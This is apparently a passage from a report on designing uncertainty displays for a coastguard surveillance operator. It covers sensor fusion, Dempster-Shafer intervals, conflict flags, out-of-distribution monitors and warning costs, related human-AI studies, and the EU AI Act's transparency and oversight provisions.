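A second source that only repeats the first adds no evidence. Suppose a neighbouring coastguard station sends the operator a picture of the area that it received over a data link from her own radar. Software that doesn't account for the link will count the same evidence twice and show 65% instead of 24%. If a third station passes on the same picture, the figure rises to 92%. Using the losses from earlier, 92% would justify launching the boat at once, but at 24% the operator should first ask for the patrol aircraft if it is available.

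Sensors that share no equipment can also produce overlapping evidence. Tonight's contact is drifting slowly and has no transponder signal. Suppose 40% of contacts that need inspection lack a signal, compared with 10% of harmless ones. If the two signs were independent, 24% of contacts needing inspection would show both (0.6 × 0.4), but only 1% of harmless contacts would (0.1 × 0.1). The evidence would favour "inspect" by 24 to 1, and the probability would be 56%, about the same as the score on her display.

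But a dead battery makes a yacht both drift and stop transmitting. If 5% of harmless contacts show both signs, the evidence favours "inspect" by only 4.8 to 1, and the probability is 20%. Developers can avoid this mistake by counting how often the two signs occur together in the trial records instead of multiplying their separate rates.

When the radar and camera reports conflict and are equally strong, the probability returns to 5%, the same as if neither sensor had classified the contact. The figure is right in both cases and below the operator's 10% threshold for sending the boat, but she should respond differently to each. If the sensors disagree, one of the two reports is misleading, and finding out which one could change her decision. If she finds that the camera image was too blurred to use, the probability rises to 24% and she should send the boat. If the radar track was faulty, it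 falls to 0.9%. Looking at the camera image again might take ten seconds. If neither sensor has classified the contact, she has no report to recheck, so she has to wait for new data or go and get some.

### Belief intervals

*Dempster-Shafer theory* is one way to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Each sensor divides a total of 1 among "inspect", "do not inspect" and an unassigned part for what its evidence doesn't settle. *Belief* in "inspect" is the amount assigned to it, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the amount assigned to "do not inspect". Atoyan and colleagues describe these as lower and upper bounds. With no evidence, the whole 1 is unassigned, so belief in "inspect" is 0 and its plausibility is 1.

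Now suppose the radar puts 0.6 on "inspect", the camera puts 0.6 on "do not inspect", and each leaves 0.4 unassigned. Dempster's rule multiplies every possible pair:

| Radar | Camera | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (0.6) | Do not inspect (0.6) | 0.36 | Contradiction |
| Inspect (0.6) | Unassigned (0.4) | 0.24 | Inspect |
| Unassigned (0.4) | Do not inspect (0.6) | 0.24 | Do not inspect |
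| Unassigned (0.4) | Unassigned (0.4) | 0.16 | Unassigned |

The rule removes the contradictory 0.36 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.64. This leaves 0.375 on "inspect", 0.375 on "do not inspect" and 0.25 unassigned. Belief in "inspect" is therefore 0.375 and its plausibility is 0.625. An interval from 0.375 to 0.625 looks different from one from 0 to 1, even though a single probability would be 5% for both contacts.

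Critics have long objected to removing the contradictory part. In a well-known type of example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two sources disagree almost completely. The radar might put 0.99 on "smuggler" and 0.01 on "drifting yacht", while the camera puts 0.99 on "fishing boat" and 0.01 on "drifting yacht". The yacht is the only label they share, so the rule gives it a belief of 1 after removing the contradictions, even though each sensor gave it only 0.01.

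Defenders of the rule can fairly blame the inputs, because neither sensor should have ruled out a label completely. If 0.1 of each sensor's belief is moved from its top label to the unassigned part, belief in the yacht falls to about 0.01, and the smuggler and the fishing boat get about 0.47 each. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would also produce absurd certainty about the yacht from the original figures.

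Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues also object, in *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*, that Dempster's rule is incompatible with probabilities based on frequencies. Suppose the camera software labels a contact ten times, seven times as "smuggler" and three times as "fishing boat", and each label is treated as certain. A simple count gives 70% for "smuggler". Dempster's rule gives no answer, because when certain labels contradict each other it has to divide by zero. Blasch and colleagues recommend a different rule, which returns the conflicting share of belief to the options that caused the conflict.

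For a surveillance display, the biggest problem arises when the operator compares belief with her threshold for acting. In the example with the 0.6 values, belief in "inspect" is 0.375, well above her 10% threshold, so she might send the boat. But the two reports cancel out, and only 5% of contacts on this coast need inspection. The developers could add this base rate as a third source, with 0.05 on "inspect" and 0.95 on "do not inspect". The rule then gives exactly 5%, with nothing unassigned, but it gives the same result for a contact with no other evidence, so the interval no longer distinguishes conflicting reports from no reports.

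The 0.36 that the rule discards is the direct measure of disagreement between the sensors. The interval doesn't measure it directly, because a single sensor that put 0.375 on each option would produce the same interval as the radar and camera together. Whatever mathematics the software uses, the display should therefore show the operator a probability to compare with her threshold, and show conflict separately.

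### What the operator needs at each level

The surveillance operator needs more than the combined probability. The table below groups her needs by the four levels of uncertainty in Endsley and Jones's model: data, comprehension, projection and decision. Newton, Fiore and LaViola (2017), in *An External Cognition Framework for Visualizing Uncertainty in Support of Situation Awareness*, use the first three to propose what a display should show. They report no test of their framework with operators.

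| Level | What the operator needs to know | What the display could say |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sensors contribute | "Radar and camera" |
| Data | Whether each sensor is working, and how reliable it is now | "Camera: no clear image" |
| Data | How old the data are | "Last camera image 12 minutes ago" |
| Data | What is missing, and why | "No transponder signal; receiver working" |
| Data | Which sources have the same origin | "North station repeats local radar" |
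| Comprehension | Whether the sensors agree | "Radar and camera disagree" |
| Comprehension | How likely the combined label is to be right | "Smuggler 55%, drifting vessel 25%" |
| Projection | How much the forecast could vary | "Reaches beach in 36–72 minutes" |
| Decision | Whether the uncertainty affects the action | "Send boat only if radar is right" |

Several of these items match types of uncertainty that Chung and Wark found in the literature. Their list of 11 includes *completeness*, *consistency*, *currency* (how long ago the event happened), *lineage* (the path by which the information arrived) and *interrelatedness* (how far it depends on other information). Designers could easily overlook lineage and interrelatedness, but without them the operator cannot tell when three stations are passing on the same radar picture.

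The confidence a sensor reports needs checking, just as the system's scores do. Blasch and colleagues separate this "self-confidence" from confidence in the fused result. For example, tracking software usually calculates a margin of error for a boat's position, but the real error may be larger. The service should check the reported margins against known positions, such as those of its own patrol boat, and display the error it finds.

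It might be tempting to combine all the data items into one quality score. Blasch, in *Derivation of a Reliability Metric for Fused Data Decision Making*, notes that users typically know neither the quality of the data they see nor when the system collected them. He proposes the formula

reliability = accuracy × confidence × timeliness

in which each factor runs from 0 to 1. He derives the score mathematically and doesn't test it with operators.

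A score like this could help software choose between sensors, but it would be little help to the operator in deciding what to do. Accurate but old data might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and fresh but inaccurate data might get the same score from 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9. She could update the old data by pointing the camera at the contact again, but she would need a different sensor to get more accurate data.

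The age of the data matters because sensors update at different rates. Bliss and colleagues note that some weather information in a cockpit may be a minute or two old while other items on the same screen are much older, and that pilots may wrongly assume it is all equally fresh. How quickly information goes out of date depends on what it describes. A boat's type does not change, but a boat that can do 30 knots could be anywhere within half a nautical mile of its last known position after one minute, and within 5 nautical miles after ten.

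Missing data can be evidence, but only if the equipment is working. With the figures used above, a missing transponder signal favours "inspect" by 4 to 1 and raises the probability from 5% to 17%, enough to justify sending the boat. If the receiver has failed, every boat appears to lack a signal, so the probability stays at 5%. The display should therefore distinguish a working receiver that detected no signal from one that was not working.

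Comprehension includes judging whether the reports describe one vessel or two and how likely the label is to be right. Newton and colleagues give the example of a system that combines data from several sensors and identifies an object as a boat. The operator may doubt the sensors or the algorithm that named the object. They need to know which one is in doubt, because a better camera image would do little to correct a faulty algorithm.

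Projection adds uncertainty even when the label is certain. Suppose a smuggler is 6 nautical miles from the beach and moving at 5 to 10 knots, and the patrol boat needs 45 minutes to get there. A display that uses the average speed of 7.5 knots would show a landing in 48 minutes, 3 minutes after the patrol boat could arrive. But the smuggler could land in anywhere from 36 to 72 minutes. If the operator sees that range, she can launch earlier or ask the police to wait on the beach.

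Atoyan and colleagues describe a study by Lipshitz and Strauss of 102 cases in which decision makers dealt with uncertainty by collecting more information, filling gaps with assumptions, weighing the options, preparing for the worst or ignoring the uncertainty. A display can encourage the operator to collect more information by naming the quickest useful check, such as "replay last clear camera image". It can also show when no check is worth making because the operator should do the same thing whatever the result.

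### Airline crews whose radars disagreed

In the most relevant experiment on sensor conflict, Bliss and colleagues had 15 airline crews, each a captain and a first officer, fly a simulator from New York to Miami and back. They analysed the results of only 12 crews because the weather display was not synchronised with the simulator for the other three. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each of six possible weather events, the crew saw two weather pictures side by side, one from the aircraft's own radar and one from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars. The crew then decided whether to change course.

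Sometimes both pictures showed the weather, and sometimes only one did. The crews rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weather shown by | Confidence that the weather existed | Confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both radars | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Onboard radar only | Not stated | 90.4 |
| Ground radar only | 68.1 | 86.6 |

When only the ground radar showed weather, the crews were much less sure that it was there, but nearly as sure of their decision. That can be reasonable, since a pilot who thinks there is a 68% chance of a storm may be quite certain that going round it is sensible. But judged against a scoring key drawn up by two airline captains, the crews made the right choice in only 171 of 288 decisions (59%), so their confidence in their decisions, at around 90 out of 100, was much too high.

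The results on accuracy are puzzling. Bliss and colleagues expected crews to decide better when the radars agreed. But in their statistical model, compared with when both radars showed weather, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only the ground radar showed it and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. Bliss and colleagues nevertheless treat the effect of agreement as support for showing the same information twice. They also conclude that confidence in the onboard radar led crews to make some wrong decisions when only the ground radar showed weather, the condition in which crews did best.

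One possible explanation is that the crews were much less likely to change course when only the ground radar showed weather. If staying on course was usually scored as correct for those events, the crews would have scored well without reading the displays any better. Each condition had only two weather events, so the result may also depend on which events the researchers chose. The model also seems to treat the 288 decisions as independent, although each crew made 24 of them and a wrong choice at 160 miles tended to carry over to the shorter distances. It would be unwise to conclude from this study that conflict makes decisions better or worse.

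The study is more useful as evidence of how pilots use their knowledge of a source. Crews' comments suggested that they would usually pay more attention to the onboard radar because its sensors were on the aircraft. Endsley and Kiris expected fusion to remove this cue. The crews could use it because the two pictures stayed separate and they knew where each came from. The experiment didn't test a fused picture or a warning that the radars disagreed, so it doesn't show whether either would have helped.

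### Fused displays tested with fighter pilots

Researchers have tested fused displays with fighter pilots, but mainly to see whether fusion itself was useful. Muller (2006), in *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, combined ordinary and infrared images for pilots looking for targets. She recorded people thinking aloud as they interpreted images from several sensors, then designed software to combine the images in a similar way. This is a sensible response to the black-box problem, because pilots may find the result easier to follow if the software combines images roughly as they would.

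Fighter pilots then used the images in simulated combat. Muller measured how quickly and accurately they identified targets and how confident they were, and reports that the method showed promise for improving speed and accuracy. Muller counted differences as significant at the 10% level, which is less strict than the usual 5%.

One of her examples also shows how fusion can hide a disagreement. While preparing an infrared image, she removed vehicles that did not appear in the ordinary image of the same scene. She may have had a good reason to do this in the experiment, but on an operational display, an object visible only in infrared might be what the pilot needs to see, and the finished picture would give no sign that it had been there.

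Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, had military pilots fight one another in a simulator using fused data. One display showed the zones in which the pilot's own missiles and the enemy's were likely to succeed, another showed only the enemy's zone, and a third showed neither. Pilots attacked best and understood the situation better when they could see both zones, but they evaded best when they saw only the enemy's. The surveillance operator may likewise need different details to identify a contact than to work out how to intercept it.

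None of these displays told pilots how reliable each sensor was, but a more recent proposal from the US Air Force Institute of Technology would. *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) describes a display for deciding whether an aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. For each possible identity, every sensor gives figures for belief, disbelief and ignorance. The software combines these into an overall result, and the pilot can see both the result and what each sensor contributed.

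In one of their examples, the overall result is "enemy" even though one sensor points to "neutral". The pilot can use what he knows about the situation to decide which sensors to rely on, or try to get more information. The slide attributes both the neutral reading and one of the enemy readings to sensor 2. This is presumably a numbering mistake, and it shows how confusing such a display becomes if a single label is wrong.

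The presentation reports no test with pilots. Couch and Miller accept that a person can't take full part in a decision while AI speeds it up. In their design, the pilot only supervises the sensors and the fusion, but takes full part in the final identification. Having to read three figures for every sensor before each decision could use up much of the time that fusion saves.

### A layered display for the surveillance operator

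A layered display would let the operator see the main result at a glance and look up the rest when she needs it. Each contact on her map could have one mark showing the combined probability, in whichever format the service has chosen. A conflict flag would appear beside the mark only when a disagreement between sensors could change her decision. If she selected the contact, a panel would show what each source had contributed.

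The software could decide when to show the flag by recalculating the probability without each sensor in turn. If the new figure fell on the other side of the operator's 10% threshold, the decision would depend on that sensor:

| Radar evidence | Camera evidence | Combined | Without radar | Without camera | Mark beside the contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 for | 6 to 1 for | 65% | 24% | 24% | None |
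| 6 to 1 for | 6 to 1 against | 5% | 0.9% | 24% | "Sensors disagree" |
| 6 to 1 against | 6 to 1 against | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | None |
| 6 to 1 for | No image | 24% | 5% | 24% | "Radar only" |

In the last row, the sensors don't disagree, but the operator would be sending her only boat based on the radar alone. That deserves a different mark, because she needs to find a second source rather than work out which sensor is wrong. The software also has to remove all sources with the same origin together. Otherwise, two copies of the same radar picture would seem to confirm each other, and neither mark would appear.

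For the contact in the second row, the detail panel might look like this:

| Source | Evidence | Condition | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local radar | 6 to 1 for inspection | Working | 4 seconds old |
| Camera | 6 to 1 against inspection ("fishing boat") | Fog | 12 minutes old |
| Transponder receiver | Not counted | Out of service | 3 hours old |
| North station | Not counted: repeats local radar | Working | 9 seconds old |

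The operator can now see that the evidence against inspection comes from one camera image taken 12 minutes ago. The image's age alone doesn't make it useless, because the vessel won't have changed type since then. But the fog may already have blurred it, or the software may since have matched it to the wrong radar track. She replays the image to check. If it clearly shows nets and a wheelhouse, and the track has been unbroken ever since, she can leave the contact alone. If it shows a grey smudge, she should ignore the camera's label, which leaves a probability of 24% and a good reason to send the boat to inspect.

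Atoyan and colleagues support this division between the map and the panel. They recommend that operators always be able to reach the raw data, though it need not be on the main screen. They also argue that a display should show uncertainty continuously, because experienced operators build their understanding before the moment of decision. They cite a 1998 finding by Andre and Cutler that operators tend to take more risks when the display doesn't show uncertainty. The probability and the flag should therefore stay on the map, and the panel should open with a single click, since pilots in an earlier study did worse when advice took effort to request.

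Designers could instead put everything in the contact's symbol. Newton and colleagues suggest using strong colours for fresh data, pale colours for old data and more transparent colours for ambiguous data. On a busy map, though, the operator might find it hard to tell a pale symbol from a transparent one, and so to know whether the data were old or ambiguous. The panel avoids this confusion by stating the age directly, as in "12 minutes old". If the service prefers graphics, it could use an arrangement that Atoyan and colleagues illustrate for identifying targets, with separate bars for the combined result, the reliability of the information and the amount of conflict.

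Little research shows how well such a combination would work. Chung and Wark found few guidelines for showing several types of uncertainty on one display, and called for more study of how adding types affects people's understanding. They also report that showing uncertainty improved decisions on relatively easy tasks but not on harder ones. Resolving a conflict between sensors on a busy night is a hard task, so the flag may not improve the operator's decisions in the situations where it is most needed.

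Before building the display, the service can at least check how often the marks would appear by running the 1,000 contacts from the clear-weather trial through the rule. It can also compare how often the combined label was wrong for marked and unmarked contacts. If 300 contacts were marked and their labels were wrong no more often than the rest, operators would soon learn to ignore the mark. The developers could then restrict it to stronger disagreements, or correct the strength that the software assigns to each sensor.

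## Showing when the system is outside the conditions it was tested for

The detail panel shows the operator that the camera is in fog, but not how often the system is wrong in fog, because the developers ran all their trials in clear weather. She can't infer the error rate from the confidence score either, because the score can stay high, or even rise, when the system receives input unlike anything in its training data.

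### Why a strange contact can get a high score

A classifier divides 100% among the labels it knows, even if none of them fits. Suppose a very simple version of the surveillance software chooses between "smuggler" and "fishing boat" from speed alone. In its training data, the faster boats were more often smugglers, so it learned to calculate

z = (speed in knots − 15) / 5

and to convert z into a probability of "smuggler" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A boat at 15 knots scores 50%, and the fastest boat in the training data, at 25 knots, scores 88%. One night the radar picks up a helicopter flying low over the water at 60 knots. Its z is 9, so the software labels it a smuggler with more than 99.9% confidence.

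The score depends on how far the helicopter is from the boundary between the two labels. The helicopter is also far from every boat in the training data, but that distance doesn't affect the score. Recalibrating on ordinary boats wouldn't help much. Dividing z by 2.6, as in the earlier temperature scaling example, would still give a score of 97%. Real classifiers use many measurements besides speed, but they can fail in the same way, so developers need a separate check of how similar each input is to the training data.

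### Four facts to put on the display

| What the operator needs to know | Text for the surveillance display |
|---|---|
| The operating envelope | "Tested with visibility above 5 km, waves below 2 m and boats of 4–30 m" |
| Whether present conditions are inside it | "Outside tested conditions: visibility 300 m" |
| How performance falls outside it | "No trials in fog: accuracy unknown" |
| Known ways to deceive the system | "Transponder names can be false: compare registered length with radar" |

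The first line can overstate what the trial showed. If the service divides visibility into three bands and wave height into three, and separates day from night, there are 18 combinations. Even if the 1,000 trial contacts were spread evenly, each combination would have about 56 contacts, of which fewer than three would need inspection. In practice, the trial might include both rough seas and darkness, but no rough seas at night. The developers should treat such a gap as outside the envelope.

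Once the developers have run trials in fog, the third line could give a more useful result, such as "In fog: 63 of 100 contacts classified correctly (clear weather: 90)". Until then, "accuracy unknown" is the right wording, because the operator has no basis for assuming that the drop is small or large.

The display needs a separate line for deception because a smuggler trying to deceive the system will make his boat look ordinary. If he broadcasts the name of a registered trawler, every measurement may stay within its usual range. The display should therefore point the operator to something harder to fake, such as the boat's size. If the trawler is 40 metres long and the radar return suggests a boat of about 12 metres, the name is probably false.

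### How a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call inputs unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*. The simplest monitor checks whether each measurement is within the range found in training. A more sensitive one combines the measurements into a single distance. For each measurement x, it subtracts the training average m and divides by the standard deviation s, which is the typical spread:

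distance = √[((x₁ − m₁) / s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂) / s₂)² + …]

Suppose visibility in the training data averaged 12 km with a standard deviation of 3 km, and wave height averaged 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Tonight, visibility is 0.3 km and the waves are 1.2 m high. The distance from the training average is √(3.9² + 0.5²), or about 3.9. With the same waves and 10 km of visibility, it would be 0.8. For camera images, developers can apply the same idea to the neural network's internal summary of each image.

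Next, the developers set a threshold distance, above which the display will show a warning for a new contact. They calculate the distance for held-out contacts recorded in familiar conditions. If they will accept false warnings on 5% of these contacts, they set the threshold at the distance that 95% of them stay below.

To tell the operator whether current conditions are inside the operating envelope, the monitor should measure how far they are from the trial cases rather than from the training data. If the developers had trained the system on some foggy images but never run a trial in fog, a monitor based on the training data would give no warning on a foggy night, even though nobody would know how accurate the system is in those conditions.

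*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed that health models failed on unseen data, and that existing methods could tell familiar data sets from unfamiliar ones with high accuracy for images, audio and motion data. But telling two whole data sets apart is probably easier than deciding when gradually changing conditions, such as thickening mist, have moved outside those the system was tested for.

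### What false warnings cost

Suppose 20 of 1,000 contacts are truly unfamiliar, and the operator spends five minutes on an extra check after each warning. The developers are considering two thresholds:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar contacts caught | False warnings | Share of warnings right | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 (5%) | 25% | 325 minutes |
| High | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 (1%) | 50% | 100 minutes |

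With the low threshold, three in four warnings are false because unfamiliar contacts, such as smugglers, are rare. The high threshold saves the operator 225 minutes but misses six more unfamiliar contacts. The low threshold is therefore better only if catching each additional one is worth about 38 minutes of the operator's time.

False warnings do more harm if she takes them as a reason to dismiss the system's flag. With the low threshold, about 7 of the 140 flags in the clear-weather trial would carry a false warning. If she kept the boat in harbour each time, she would add an average loss of about 2.2 units per flag, or about 15 units in all, the same as 15 needless trips. The warning should give her an action, such as "Check radar track before deciding", because "Unreliable" sounds like an instruction to ignore the contact.

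Fog affects every contact at once, so the display should show one banner across the top of the map. If the same warning appeared beside all 30 contacts, the operator couldn't pick out the one that was unfamiliar to the system for another reason, such as the helicopter.

### What the monitor misses

An input monitor can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. Suppose smugglers buy old fishing boats and start travelling at fishing speeds. Every contact now resembles boats from the trial, but the system labels the smugglers as fishermen. If smuggling becomes rarer, a larger share of flags will also be wrong, even though each flagged boat still looks like those in the trial. The service can discover these changes only from inspection results.

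The monitor can also react to harmless differences. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a detector called Detectron and warns that its high sensitivity could stop people from using a model in new places. In one test, the model had learned from pictures of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly flagged pictures of people with darker skin. The paper also gives an example in which Detectron clears a model from hospital A for use at hospitals B and C but not at D, so patients at D might receive worse care.

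A coastal community that fishes from an unusual type of boat might set off warnings every night. Its crews could face more inspections, or get less help from a system that works well for everyone else. Raising the warning threshold would reduce the warnings but hide other problems. The paper recommends collecting richer and more diverse data as the main way to make a model reliable. Here, that would mean adding those boats to the training data and the trials.

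### Whether people notice unfamiliar cases themselves

The display could do less if operators noticed unfamiliar cases without help. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using three tasks with 1,296 participants each. In two tasks, participants predicted how defendants would behave, using different sets of court records (ICPSR and COMPAS). In the third, participants identified a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the AI's training data and ten unlike them, such as defendants younger than those in the training data.

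| Task | AI, familiar cases | People alone, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The AI was less accurate on unfamiliar cases in every task, but ignoring it would rarely have helped. People also found the unfamiliar defendants harder to judge, so they were at most 0.9 points more accurate than the AI. On the professions task, the AI remained 8.2 points more accurate than people working alone, so a warning that made participants reject its answers would have lowered their accuracy. Operators therefore need to know how far performance falls as well as whether conditions are unfamiliar.

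On both defendant tasks, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases, and they were less likely to agree with its mistakes. On the ICPSR task, at least part of the drop must have a cause other than participants sensing the AI's limits, because both results also held for participants who never saw its predictions. On the professions task, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on unfamiliar cases.

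Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful on the defendant tasks, but they were no less likely to accept its wrong predictions. They were also more likely to name age (ICPSR) or race (COMPAS) as an important factor in their decisions.

People seem to do better when the display marks unfamiliar cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had participants adjust an AI's predictions. The ideal adjustment was larger for unfamiliar cases, but people who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases adjusted the two kinds by similar amounts. Their answers were 143–176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

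In a second experiment, *Warnings and Endorsements* tested adding a warning to unfamiliar cases, an "endorsement" to familiar ones, or both. The warning cut people's distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If these percentages carry over between experiments, people with both messages would still be 24–41% further off than those who saw only one kind of case. The messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the training range. These results suggest that the surveillance display should state when conditions are inside the envelope, rather than leave the operator to infer it from the absence of a warning.

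Participants in the health study also saw a score for how familiar the data were, and they were less willing to make a medical decision when it was low. But willingness is a weaker test than the accuracy of decisions. The study also called its measure a "confidence score". On the surveillance display, operators could mistake a score with that name for the system's confidence in its label. The system could label a helicopter with 99.9% confidence when the familiarity score is close to zero.

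### Describing the kinds of case in which the system fails

A monitor compares inputs with past data, but trial records can also show which familiar kinds of cases the system handles badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

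For the surveillance system, the developers could sort the 140 flags by type of contact. Suppose 45 were drifting boats under 10 metres long, and only 5 of those needed inspection. Flags on such boats would be right 11% of the time, compared with 42% for the other 95 flags. The display could add "Often mistakes small drifting boats for smugglers: 5 of 45 flags right". On a quiet night, the operator should still send the boat to inspect such a contact, because 11% is just above her threshold of 10%. On a busy night, when the threshold is 18%, she should leave the contact and use the boat elsewhere.

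General warnings are easier to write because they don't require anyone to analyse the errors, but they seem to achieve less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using chatbots and similar systems in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its diagnostic advice. The reviewers considered descriptions of where an AI tends to fail more promising, though their evidence was limited and included the study by Cabrera and colleagues.

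Vicente and Matute (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In three experiments in a medical setting, warnings made people less likely to pick up the AI's biases. Perhaps explicit information about bias and error works better than a standing disclaimer, or perhaps it is easier to keep people from absorbing a bias than to get them to reject a particular answer. Neither explanation supports putting "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the surveillance screen, where the operator would see the same words in fog and in clear weather.

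### Systems that report their own competence

A system can also estimate how well it will do a task before starting it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online experiment in which people worked with a simulated robot that moved through a grid. They could steer the robot or let it drive itself. Operators who first received the robot's assessment of its own proficiency at the task performed better than those who didn't, and their trust matched the robot's ability more closely. They also reported slightly more trust.

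Conlon and colleagues measured trust partly by how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, which is more informative than a questionnaire alone. However, the grid used in the study contained few surprises. A robot can forecast its performance only for hazards that its software represents, and fog would cause trouble for the surveillance system because its software doesn't represent fog.

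A related approach trains a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, plan to test this on a task very like the surveillance operator's. Their software, called Cognitive Shadow, learns how experts make decisions. The second model looks for patterns in the software's errors and uses them to estimate how reliable its advice is in the current situation. It might learn, for example, that the advice is usually wrong for small boats near the harbour mouth. But the second model needs past errors to learn from, so it is likely to predict errors poorly in conditions with no records, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would still be necessary.

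A third option is to keep a running record of how each source has performed. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, describe such a record for rescue and military teams who see digital information overlaid on their surroundings. It counts how often other evidence confirmed a source's reports (α), contradicted them (β) or left them unresolved (γ):

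reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

Suppose other evidence has confirmed 900 of the surveillance system's labels and contradicted 100, giving a reliability of 90%. If the next ten labels are made in fog and are all wrong, the figure falls only to 89%, because it still includes the 900 correct labels from clear weather. To show the drop in fog, the service would need a separate record for each kind of weather, or one limited to recent cases. Unresolved reports also lower the figure, and these would include many contacts that the boat never inspects.

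Wilchek and colleagues let users choose how cautiously the record changes. In their earlier study of search and rescue, people with cautious settings had lower trust scores and took longer to decide. Different settings could also give two surveillance operators different figures for the same camera, so the service should choose one setting for everybody. In the earlier study, people received reliability information mainly as speech or text. It is still unclear how best to show it within the user's view, perhaps as a coloured border.

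### Whether the operator does better when she takes over

A warning helps only if the operator can respond well to it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people with different levels of experience supervised exploring robots and decided when to intervene. Novices intervened less effectively than experienced supervisors, and in some scenarios they did worse than the robot exploring alone.

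The novices were nevertheless as confident as the experts. Among the 19 participants who gave ratings, average confidence was 7.0 for novices, 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for people in between. The reported test statistic is 23.3, while the published averages and spreads imply about 9, but the difference between groups would be significant either way. An inexperienced watchkeeper might therefore respond to "Outside tested conditions" with a confident decision that makes things worse. She needs a procedure, such as calling the supervisor or asking for the patrol aircraft.

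Schulze and colleagues have so far tested only people working without AI. Their 35 participants, mostly students, classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting suspicious features. About 81% of their classifications were correct, but they missed between 25% and 40% of the suspect vessels, depending on the scenario. Trained watchkeepers may do better, but switching off the AI's advice may not restore safety.

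Neither experiment tested a warning about an AI's limits. Trials of such warnings with professional operators are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

### Before, during or after the shift

Operators can learn about the system's limits in training, from a live display or in a review afterwards. The National Academies committee describes a disagreement about which is best. Endsley and the US Air Force argue for live information because a system that learns can change after its operators are trained, leaving them with an outdated idea of what it can do. Miller (2021) replies that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate an AI system as they use it. He would put the information in training, planning and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. The committee leaves the question to further research.

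Each argument is sound for a different kind of information. The operating envelope and the known methods of deception rarely change during a shift, so the operator can study them beforehand, when she has time to ask questions. But she can't learn in training that fog came in at 22:40, so that has to appear on the display in a form she can read at a glance. The pilots with the icing aid also benefited from live information, although it described the aid's confidence rather than its operating envelope.

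A briefing could narrow the gap between the two. If the forecast predicts fog, the shift might start with the message "Fog is likely after 22:00. Camera labels will be unreliable in fog." The operator could then ask for the patrol aircraft to stand by before she needs it. The robot experiment supports giving an assessment before the task, though it did not compare this with a live warning.

Explanations that take more than a few seconds to follow are best left for a later review. The operator and her supervisor could replay the foggy hours, compare the labels with the inspection results and add any new pattern of errors to the briefing card, but a review comes too late to help with tonight's contact. Software updates need special care because, as the committee points out, suppliers can change a system remotely with little notice to the operator. After an update, the service should recheck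 the envelope and tell operators what has changed before the next shift.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the developer) must give the deployer (the organisation using the system) instructions that state the system's tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For a high-risk surveillance system, the instructions would clearly need to cover the effect of fog on the camera.

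Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output when necessary. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to deliberate manipulation. The instructions must also state the accuracy figures and the metrics used.

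These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include some in law enforcement and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Whether the surveillance system would count as high-risk depends on its exact purpose. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

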